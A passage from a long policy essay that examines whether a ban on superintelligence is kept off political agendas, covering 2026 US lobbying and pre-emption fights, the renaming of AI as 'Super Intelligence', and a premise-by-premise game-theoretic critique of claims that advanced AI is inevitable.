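Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a real rule and also be someone the managers are glad to lose. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches. On either account, the dispute was about evaluating models, which is part of how to build AI. So even if the researchers are right on every point, the case is not a nondecision about whether to build it.

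Companies can be targets too. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Donald Trump responded by calling the existential threat a "hoax", writing that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and singling out Amodei by name.

This looks more like Bachrach and Baratz's second form than anything OpenAI did, because someone able to impose penalties hinted at them in direct reply to a demand for slower development. The hint was credible because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though that designation came before Amodei's essay and so can't have been punishment for it. But the hint didn't silence Amodei, who briefed the UN Security Council on AI eleven days after the essay appeared. He had also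 asked for a slower pace, which concerns when to build advanced AI rather than whether to build it.

Politicians face a different sanction, the loss of their seats. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into campaign groups of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

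Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The group says it wants a single national framework for AI, and argues that a patchwork of state laws would make America lose its lead. But its advertisements against Bores attacked his former employer's work for the immigration authorities. The group may have chosen that subject only because it moves voters, but the choice also means that voters could reject the sponsor of an AI law without hearing anything about AI.

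Despite this spending, the publication Transformer judged in November 2026 that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the midterms and that pro-safety groups had done well. Even when a candidate does lose, the defeat is public, so it isn't evidence of a nondecision. Evidence of a nondecision would be a case such as a legislator drafting a ban on superintelligence and withdrawing it after a donor called.

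Anthropic's gift to Public First Action could count as co-optation if groups that rely on a frontier developer's money become reluctant to ask whether anyone should build frontier AI. There is no evidence that Public First Action wanted to ask that question and dropped it.

### Appeals to accepted norms

A person using the third form only has to show that a demand offends a value the audience already holds, and doesn't need to threaten anyone. Bachrach and Baratz mention branding a proposal unpatriotic or socialistic, and sending it to a committee for long study.

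Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 appealed to several such values. The phrase "globalist scheme" appealed to national independence. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes his refusal to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", which appealed to prosperity. His claim the same day that whoever wins superintelligence wins appealed to patriotism. His administration had already written the appeal to prosperity into an executive order in June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributes American leadership partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

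He also questioned the critics' record, telling the assembly that the people who now warn that AI will kill everyone are the ones who predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years. The 2018 UN report he apparently had in mind made no such prediction, as Borenstein (2026) points out in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* Checking how accurate someone's past forecasts were is a legitimate form of argument, even when the example is wrong.

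Trump's defenders can say that he was giving reasons, and that politics would be impossible if nobody could appeal to sovereignty or growth. Other leaders were also free to answer him, and several did.

 

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for "responsible pacing" of AI less than an hour before Trump spoke. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said after Trump that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred to cooperate. Roytburg reports that more than 20 mostly European countries had urged binding safety measures before the assembly opened, though neither the United States nor China joined them. Trump's speech therefore openly refused the demand for restraint but did not stop it.

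Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that Trump and Guterres were both pushing people to pick a team. He said the interesting debate was over which mechanisms provide control over powerful systems. That view is reasonable, but it replaces the question of whether to build advanced AI with the question of how to build it. People often make this substitution without wanting to suppress anything.

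A label can discredit a challenge faster than a speech can. The best known is "doomer", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage by spreading a "doomer narrative". The word describes someone who expects a catastrophe, so it hides the position of people who oppose superintelligence for other reasons, perhaps because they don't want a few companies to own it. "Anti-innovation" has a similar defect. When Greg Casar presented the bill to ban superintelligence, he spoke enthusiastically about the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring, Roll Call reports.

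The investor Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". If he is right that people would die, this is a serious objection to any ban. Opponents of superintelligence use strong language too. Bernie Sanders called it "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where AI may go next.

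A label counts as a nondecision only if it kept a challenge from being decided. An email in which an official drops an agenda item for fear of looking like a doomer would be sufficient evidence, but no such email has surfaced.

Long study, the procedural version of this method, hasn't obviously kept the question off the agenda either. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the loss of human control the day before Trump spoke, and Guterres relied on it in his own speech.

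### Pre-empting the states

The fourth form is the least direct, because the people who use it change the rules or symbols that affect all later demands and needn't respond to any particular one. In the United States the main rule at issue is pre-emption, by which federal law overrides state law.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

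Trump then tried an executive order that December. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of broadband money, and called for federal legislation to override state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress.

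A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), described the December order as protecting American AI innovation. There is a respectable case for the order. Companies sell the same model in every state, and complying with fifty sets of rules is hardest for small firms. If one state banned superintelligence, the laboratory might just move to another. Many people who want a ban would agree that it should be national.

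But this argument assumes that Congress will take up the issues that the states have to drop. If Congress overrode the states and then passed nothing, it would close fifty forums and provide no replacement. State legislatures limit what a gatekeeper in Washington can block, just as a way around a committee does in the voting models.

So far the fight has been over laws such as Colorado's, California's and New York's, which all concern how companies build or use AI. No state has a prominent ban on superintelligence for the federal government to override, so the condition that someone has made a demand isn't met. If a state passed a ban and a general federal rule voided it without anyone in Congress having considered one, most of the conditions would be met. The rule's backers would be easy to identify, and the states' record of regulating AI would provide the comparison.

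### Renaming AI

Symbols can change as well as rules. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the change, quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

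The official reason for the order is that the name "artificial intelligence" implies that the tools merely copy human thinking, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes the reason given in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump had told the UN that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

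The order defines Super Intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are unless someone changes them separately. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, warns organisations that they will have to manage two vocabularies, which may not always refer to the same systems.

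The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a new definition as draft legislation, which made it due on 28 November. No report of it had appeared by early December, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published on 6 December, still gives the old statutory definition. Kratsios owed the draft to the president, not the public, so he may have delivered it on time.

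Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence defines it as "an artificial intelligence system" with certain abilities, and would have a Department of Artificial Intelligence enforce the ban. An official who summarized the bill in the required vocabulary would have to write that a Department of Super Intelligence would prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning a Super Intelligence system with certain abilities. The bill's legal effect would be the same, because it defines its own terms, but the summary would be hard to follow.

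The problem is worse in ordinary speech, because people rarely define their terms. "Ban superintelligence" used to mean that nobody should build a certain kind of future machine. In the government's vocabulary, it sounds like a plan to outlaw spam filters and the software that reads mammograms. It also sounds too late, because if Super Intelligence is already in use, there seems to be no point in asking whether anyone should build it.

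Statements by supporters of the technology are ambiguous too. In early November Trump posted that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", which could mean that he wants machines to surpass humanity or only that he supports computing in general. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the home page of SI.gov, announces a race for Super Intelligence that "we intend to win", but also discusses data centres and school competitions.

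Nobody knows whether the renaming will weaken proposals for a ban, and it could strengthen them. People angry about chatbots or electricity bills might now support banning "super intelligence" even if they have no view about future machines. "Super" may also make ordinary AI sound more alarming. Trump said in December that it "might be too super" at times. Pollsters could test the effect by asking the same question with and without a definition. Until they do, a change in the answers will be hard to interpret.

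Some of the circumstances look suspicious, although evidence of a possible effect isn't evidence of intent. Politico described the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). Sanders and Casar had announced their plan for a ban earlier in September, and before the signing, Croxton noted in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the new name was already a term of art.

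But a few days before the UN speech, according to Kovac, Trump had asked his followers to choose among "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. Any of those would have left the word "superintelligence" to the people who wanted to ban it, and someone trying to take the word from them would be unlikely to have left it out. "Super" won a later vote against "superior", with 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, but by then Trump had already used it at the UN. He has also renamed a gulf and the Defense Department, when there was no campaign for a ban to weaken. The evidence suggests that he wanted AI to sound impressive, which he more or less says himself.

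Bachrach and Baratz might have counted the order as a new symbol that strengthens the mobilization of bias, since their looser definition doesn't require intent. The order does not pass the stricter test, because it hasn't stopped anyone from making or hearing the demand for a ban, though that demand is real and conflicts with the administration's aims.

Not everyone has adopted the term "Super Intelligence" either. Trump has described people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy", but Giella found both terms on federal websites, and half of the 12 Energy Department projects in one announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would say "SI" only for systems at or close to "the high bar of super intelligence", which would bring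 the term back near its original meaning.

### Why attacks tend to come late

Roger Cobb, who helped to distinguish the public agenda from the formal one, later studied how people keep issues off both. In *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), he and fellow political scientist Marc Howard Ross ranked the strategies by the resources they require. Ignoring a demand, or denying that there is a problem, requires almost none. Attacking the people who make the demand, or placating them with a symbolic concession such as a committee, requires more. Economic, legal and physical threats require the most.

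People who want to block an issue therefore usually begin by ignoring it, and try other methods only if that fails. They tend to offer a symbolic concession before they attack, because a concession can satisfy moderate supporters without starting a fight. An attack makes it harder to keep the issue quiet, because the audience learns from it that there is something to argue about.

The history of AI since 2023 fits this only roughly. Companies mostly carried on after the pause letter. Summits and voluntary promises followed, and the big campaign funds appeared in 2025, once legislatures were considering real bills. But calling the summits symbolic concessions assumes that their hosts wanted to placate someone, and they may have wanted the summits for their own sake.

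In September 2026 the order was reversed. Trump attacked first, with the "hoax" post and the UN speech, and the voluntary Accord with AI companies came a week after the speech. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. One likely reason is that the people asking for restraint now included the heads of the companies, who were about to address the Security Council and were harder for a president to ignore than a petition.

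Several of these methods gave the question more publicity. OpenAI's exit contract made Kokotajlo well known, and in 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a race to superintelligence can end in human extinction. The attempt to silence the states led to a Senate vote of 99 to 1. The renaming has exposed many people to the word "superintelligence" who probably never had a reason to use it. Giella reports that in the first week of December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and again called on Congress to ban superintelligence.

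## Is advanced AI inevitable? The argument premise by premise

Officials may keep a ban on superintelligence off an agenda simply because they think it would make no difference. If somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one government, company or public decides, then officials who discuss only tests and audits are being realistic, and a researcher who searches their minutes for a nondecision is mistaking that realism for an exercise of power.

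That "if" is the inevitability claim. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. Each actor capable of building it gains by going ahead, whatever the others do.
3. No enforceable agreement can change that.
4. So somebody will build it.
5. So only how to build it is worth discussing.

People who say advanced AI is inevitable rarely set out the steps of the argument. On 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay on AI's dangers, in which he wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz read the essay as arguing that the prize is so large that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. A few months earlier, *Technological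 Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), by another Anthropic founder, had similarly described the path to transformative AI as "laid out ahead of us".

Officials talk more about a race. In July 2025 Donald Trump said US policy would be to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" (VOV World, 2025), and Fox News quoted his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, calling victory in the AI race "non-negotiable". Both men were talking about AI in general, and someone can want to win a race while thinking it could be called off. But the race argument relies on step 4, because coming first matters only if somebody will finish.

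### Why technology might follow one path

The boldest defence of inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the bottom. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies have to adapt to it.

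Proponents of inevitability begin with simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Isolated societies also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found irrigation, street grids, tax collectors and a standing army. Proponents reason that someone else would have invented the telephone without Bell, so someone else would presumably build superintelligence without OpenAI.

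That much is right, and it means stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. But nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult, so we can't learn from their case what happens when everyone who could make something would rather not.

Inventions also don't always arrive soon after they become possible. In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to the essay, Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace (2022) writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that delays like this one suggest the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

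Allan Dafoe argues that competition can force a society to adopt a technology it dislikes. He developed this argument as an academic, before he joined Google DeepMind, where he directs frontier safety and governance. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that technology merely opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology for as long as its neighbours do. Once one group has used it to become richer or stronger, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group, even if they all preferred the old way of life.

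His main example is Japan, whose rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how completely guns disappeared, since farmers kept many to protect their crops. Japan stayed largely isolated for about two centuries. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and demonstrated his cannon. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring the ships back, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged was determined to modernise.

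Japan, though, could neglect a technology of obvious military value for two centuries mainly because it was an island that stronger countries left alone. But competition doesn't dictate how a country responds. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed. Dafoe's theory can accommodate China because it predicts only that societies which fail to adapt will lose out. That makes it a better guide to which societies prosper over centuries than to what a particular government will do about superintelligence next year.

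### Is superintelligence feasible?

Critics of the AI industry often dispute premise 1, which is probably the hardest of the three to refute. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology companies, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

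The survey dates from March 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that the results are poor evidence about the present. The survey also covered only scaling, so a respondent who expected scaling to fail could still have expected another approach to work. Human brains show that matter can produce human intelligence, and there is no known reason why humans should be the upper limit.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including some about how fast AI would grow. It is fair to ask for better arguments, but their main concern is whether AI would escape human control, and a machine could be feasible to build without doing so. Premise 1 also doesn't specify a date, so it would be true even if superintelligence were 60 years away.

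AI Now's second criticism, which doesn't depend on the first, is that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed data centres' effects on the climate, arguing that people aren't set up to solve climate change and AGI might be. Step 5 similarly uses a prediction to remove a present choice from discussion. AI Now thinks that people who warn of extinction contribute to the problem, since they too make AI look all-powerful.

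This describes well how people use the premise, but it would apply even if the premise were true, so it is not evidence that the premise is false. People can benefit from a true belief, as oil companies benefit from the belief that oil burns.

### A game with two builders

Premise 2 is about incentives, and a simple game shows what it requires. Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The numbers below are invented and show how much one country values each outcome. The other country's payoffs follow the same pattern.

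| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 2 |

A country that holds back alone gets its worst outcome. But each of the two countries gets its best outcome when both hold back, perhaps because each thinks superintelligence might well kill its own people.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival builds. On average, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*), while building is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is better when 4 − 4*p* is more than 3 − *p*, which is when *p* is below one third.

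Premise 2 is therefore false in this game, because what a country should do depends on what it expects its rival to do. If both governments put the chance that the other will build at a half, building is worth 2.5 and holding back only 2, so both build and each forecast seems correct. If both had put the chance at one in five, both would have held back, each would have received 4 instead of 2, and their forecasts would also have seemed correct. Game theorists call this an assurance game. An adviser who convinces each side that the other will certainly build can cause the predicted race.

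If building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, it becomes the best result. Building is then worth 5 − 3*p* and holding back is worth 4 − 4*p*, so building is better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. Premise 2 is now true. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer 4 each to 2 each, but reassurance is useless because a country that felt sure of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it. Talk of inevitability does no harm here, since both would have built anyway.

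Whether the number is nearer 3 or 5 depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence would be to whoever built it. Grace models this with two players who have ten units each. Building uses up one unit. A lone builder who survives takes the other's ten, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose everything. If that chance is 50 per cent, building alone loses one unit on average, both building loses six each, and holding back while the other builds loses ten. Each player then does best by doing whatever the other does, as in the first game.

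With the same payoffs, the better choice changes at two probabilities of destruction. Below 45 per cent, building is better whatever the rival does. Above 90 per cent, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Between those thresholds, the better choice depends on what the rival is expected to do. Grace made up the payoffs, so 45 per cent has no special significance. If destruction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, which seems closer to how most people regard extinction, the first threshold would fall to about 8 per cent.

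The players may also disagree about the danger. A government that puts the chance of destruction at 1 per cent will want to build regardless of what its rival does, and a more frightened rival that knows this may decide it has to build too. More players also make restraint harder. In the first game, if a country has four rivals and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is about 34 per cent, just over the limit.

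Which of the two games are the United States and China playing? Trump has called the existential threat from AI a hoax and says that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A government that believed both claims would want to build even if China stopped, which suggests the game with the 5. Xi Jinping has called for more coordination against AI's risks, but China is also developing AI and objects to American controls on chips.

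These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because in both games a government that expects the other to build will build too. A president in the assurance game who thought China 80 per cent likely to build would also spend heavily, and might talk about winning. We could tell the games apart by seeing how one government responded after the other had credibly stopped, but neither has done so.

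Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down in September 2026, even though Amodei thought that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the view that companies always benefit from going faster. But neither company stopped, and either may have expected customers or regulators to reward it for being careful.

In another of Grace's models, a player may do better by slowing down even when the rival is certain to race. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities and none into safety. Uncontrolled AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. One player's safety work also helps the other, at half strength. With these numbers, a player does best by putting all its effort into safety and letting the rival win, because this gets the rival halfway to a safe system. The result depends on the rival using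 the safety work, which a suspicious government might refuse to do.

Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, adds that the comparison with an arms race may be mistaken, because one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, while the winner of a race to build advanced AI might be the AI itself.

### Technologies that societies turned down

Premise 3 often gets its plausibility from the belief that people never turn down a useful technology. They sometimes do.

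By 1978 Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The money had been spent, and people usually say at that stage that it is too late to ask whether to go ahead. Austria held a referendum on 5 November on whether to switch the station on, and 50.5 per cent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the reactor has never run.

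Two years earlier, Harvard had planned a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, later extended it, and appointed a board of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the dangers. The board recommended allowing the work with stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required. The council agreed in February 1977, ending the halt, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

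Human reproductive cloning is the only one of the three technologies that the whole world has so far gone without. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and almost thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. Many countries forbid reproductive cloning.

| Technology | Profit at stake | Military value | Could outsiders detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
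| Zwentendorf reactor | Modest, since Austria had other sources of power | Little | Easily |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | Unclear in 1976, very large later | Little for the work in question | Only with the scientists' cooperation |
| Human cloning | Small | None for decades | With difficulty, since a clinic could work in secret |
| Superintelligence | Potentially enormous | Potentially decisive | Fairly easily while training needs huge data centres |

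The first two columns of comparisons favour Barnett and colleagues, who argue that societies can give up a technology only if it has good substitutes, as nuclear power does, or if its benefits are slow to arrive. They concede that cloning looks like a counterexample, but point out that it would take decades to give any country an advantage. AI could provide one much sooner. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that the most profound military changes come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that a country without advanced AI could fall behind in nearly every branch of its armed forces at once. But a country that gave up only superintelligence could still use lesser AI in every branch, so it would lose only the additional advantage that superintelligence would provide.

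Drago calls the argument unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that any technology people rejected was not decisive enough. They can meet this objection by stating in advance which technologies count as decisive, since they can judge that without knowing whether people will reject them. For example, when Austria voted against nuclear power in 1978, it was already clear that the country could dam its rivers for electricity instead.

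Nuclear weapons, their preferred example, only partly support their argument. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but only nine countries have these weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. So an agreement can keep most countries from acquiring something that offers an overwhelming military advantage. But it did not prevent the weapons from existing, and if a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, limiting the number of owners would not be enough.

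Grace gives a longer list of valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution, including geoengineering, genetically modified food and some vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A infections were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that restraint is possible but can also be a terrible idea.

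Human cloning is the most instructive case for premise 3, because restraint has lasted without a binding worldwide treaty or any reliable way to catch cheats. Few people want a clone, and a scientist who made one would face disgrace or, in many countries, prison. Grace points out that countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar rules on technologies like this without negotiating them. Countries could do the same with superintelligence if most governments came to think it would probably kill them, but they won't while some governments think it will make them rich.

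### Could anyone enforce an agreement?

When building is the better choice whatever the rival does, only a change in the payoffs can give a country reason to hold back, and an enforceable agreement is one way to change them. In the game where building alone is worth 5, suppose that both countries promise to hold back, and that inspectors have an even chance of catching a country that builds in secret, which would then lose 4 through sanctions or retaliation. The expected value of cheating on a partner who keeps the promise falls from 5 to 3, as in the first game, so both countries can hold back safely if each thinks the other is likely enough to do so, even though inspectors won't catch every cheat.

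Researchers have begun to work out what such inspectors would do. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that specialised AI chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether their fingerprints matched it. Governments would also have to track where the chips went, so that nobody could train a model on hidden ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and programmes for whistleblowers. They noted that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the mechanisms involved.

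Tests are needed because a treaty without good checks can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

Checks on chips also work only while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. If better methods allowed a small team to build superintelligence with a few hundred ordinary machines, inspectors would have little to look for. Premise 3 could therefore be false now and true in ten years, and governments that put off the discussion because they believed agreement was impossible might eventually be right about that.

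At present the obstacle is mostly political. The American and Chinese governments have not reported any talks about inspections, and Kratsios has rejected global governance of AI. But a government that refuses to negotiate can't use the lack of an agreement as evidence that none is possible. Jan Kulveit, another critic of the Mechanize essay, objects that it overlooks how humanity could become better able to act together. Dafoe seems to consider this possible too. He told 80,000 Hours that if the world could coordinate, it could limit its use of AI to what was safe, even before anyone had fully solved the problem of controlling it.

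Step 4 depends on premise 3 more than its defenders usually admit. Even if no single company or country can prevent superintelligence by holding back, it doesn't follow that all of them together couldn't, just as voters together decide an election that no single voter could decide alone.

### If somebody will build it anyway

Even if all three premises are true and somebody will eventually build superintelligence, step 5 still fails because it matters when that happens. Most people care a great deal about when they die, even though death is inevitable.

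Even if advanced AI will eventually arrive, people could decide to wait 20 years, or until inspectors can detect secret training. They could also wait until developers can show that they control what they build, if the premises leave enough time for that. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay or regulation "may be possible" and rule out only giving up a transformative technology entirely. So they need a separate argument that delay would be a mistake, and they devote a section to it, arguing that automation could bring cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people.

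The case against delay deserves an answer on its merits. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. It would also mean ten more years of deaths from diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and reasonable people could weigh these differently. A delay might not even reduce the risk. Grace lists the objections that careful developers might lose ground to reckless ones, that later progress might be more abrupt, and that safety research may work best just before the dangerous system arrives. These are all arguments about whether to build now, so they can't show that the subject isn't worth discussing.

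Step 5 also leaves out who does the building. A country that believes superintelligence is coming can still refuse to fund it, and an engineer can still refuse to work on it, because being unable to stop something isn't in itself a reason to help it along. Drago finds it telling that Mechanize ended its essay by advertising for software engineers, since a company that thought its cause inevitable shouldn't need recruits. The company might still want them to make money on the way or to get there sooner, though getting there sooner is possible only if the date isn't fixed.

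Another objection to talk of inevitability is that it discourages citizens from trying to influence technology at all. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. Dafoe's reply is that reformers who misjudge what is possible will waste their efforts, and that they should push where the system won't push back just as hard. That is sound advice, but it requires a forum where people can find out which efforts would be wasted. (Whether such talk actually changes anyone's mind is a separate matter.)

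Inevitability is a better excuse for some actors than for others. A citizens' assembly in Switzerland can sensibly decide that it has no influence over laboratories in California and spend its four days on something else. The American and Chinese governments can't claim the same lack of influence, because in the first game the best reason for either to hold back would be evidence that the other was going to. Also, a minister who thinks a ban would be futile can argue this openly, with the ban on the agenda and someone present to disagree. An official who sincerely thinks a ban pointless still makes a nondecision by deleting it at the request of a company that fears it, if ministers could otherwise have considered it.

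## Whether talk of inevitability changes what people want or only what they say

Politicians and the public have been hearing for years that AI is inevitable. Industry witnesses at US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 frequently implied that nobody could prevent its development, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause was going to happen, which the study attributes to this assumption. But his prediction doesn't show what he would have chosen if a pause had been easy. Lukes's third dimension of power concerns what people want as well as what they believe, and someone can accept that AI is inevitable without wanting superintelligence any more than before.

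### Four kinds of silence

Suppose a tannery pollutes a town's river and nobody complains any more. Four of the residents once wanted clean water. One has come to prefer the river brown. Another would love to swim in it again but has stopped going to council meetings. A third praises the tannery to the neighbours but curses it at home. The fourth says nothing because she thinks nobody else minds, although most people on her street mind too.

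The resident who now likes the brown river has an adaptive preference, an idea that the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster developed in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, the fox doesn't notice his preference changing, so adaptive preference differs from deliberately training oneself to want less. It also differs from learning, because the fox should want the grapes again once he can reach them, whereas someone who moves to a city and learns to love it will usually still love it when free to leave.

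The would-be swimmer is resigned. She wants what she always wanted and has changed her mind only about her chances.

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for stating in public a preference that one doesn't hold in private. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including the people who made them. When pollsters asked East Germans a few months later whether they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. They had known they were unhappy themselves, but not how many others were.

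Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who ran the institute that conducted that poll, had described a "spiral of silence" in the 1970s, in which people, fearing isolation, watch which opinions are gaining ground and say less when they think theirs is losing. Their silence makes the opinion look weaker still. The effect seems to be real but small. A 2018 review by Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak, which accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the variation.

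People can badly misjudge what others want. In a 2022 study of 6,119 Americans by Gregg Sparkman and colleagues, 66 to 80 per cent supported various major climate policies, but on average they guessed that only 37 to 43 per cent did. Nobody seems to have run the same test for opinions about superintelligence.

| | Private wish | Public statement | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
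| Adaptive preference | Has moved towards what seems attainable | Matches the private wish | A real prospect of something else |
| Resignation | Unchanged | Matches the private wish, if anyone asks | Evidence that action could work |
| Preference falsification | Unchanged | Differs from the private wish | Anonymity or safety |
| Misjudging others | Unchanged | Little or nothing | Accurate news of what others think |

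Only adaptive preference clearly belongs to Lukes's third dimension, because people in the table's other cases still have a grievance that a patient interviewer could find. Resignation is a borderline case because Lukes includes shaping what people believe. A company that tricked people into hopelessness would be doing part of what he describes, but those people would still have their grievance.

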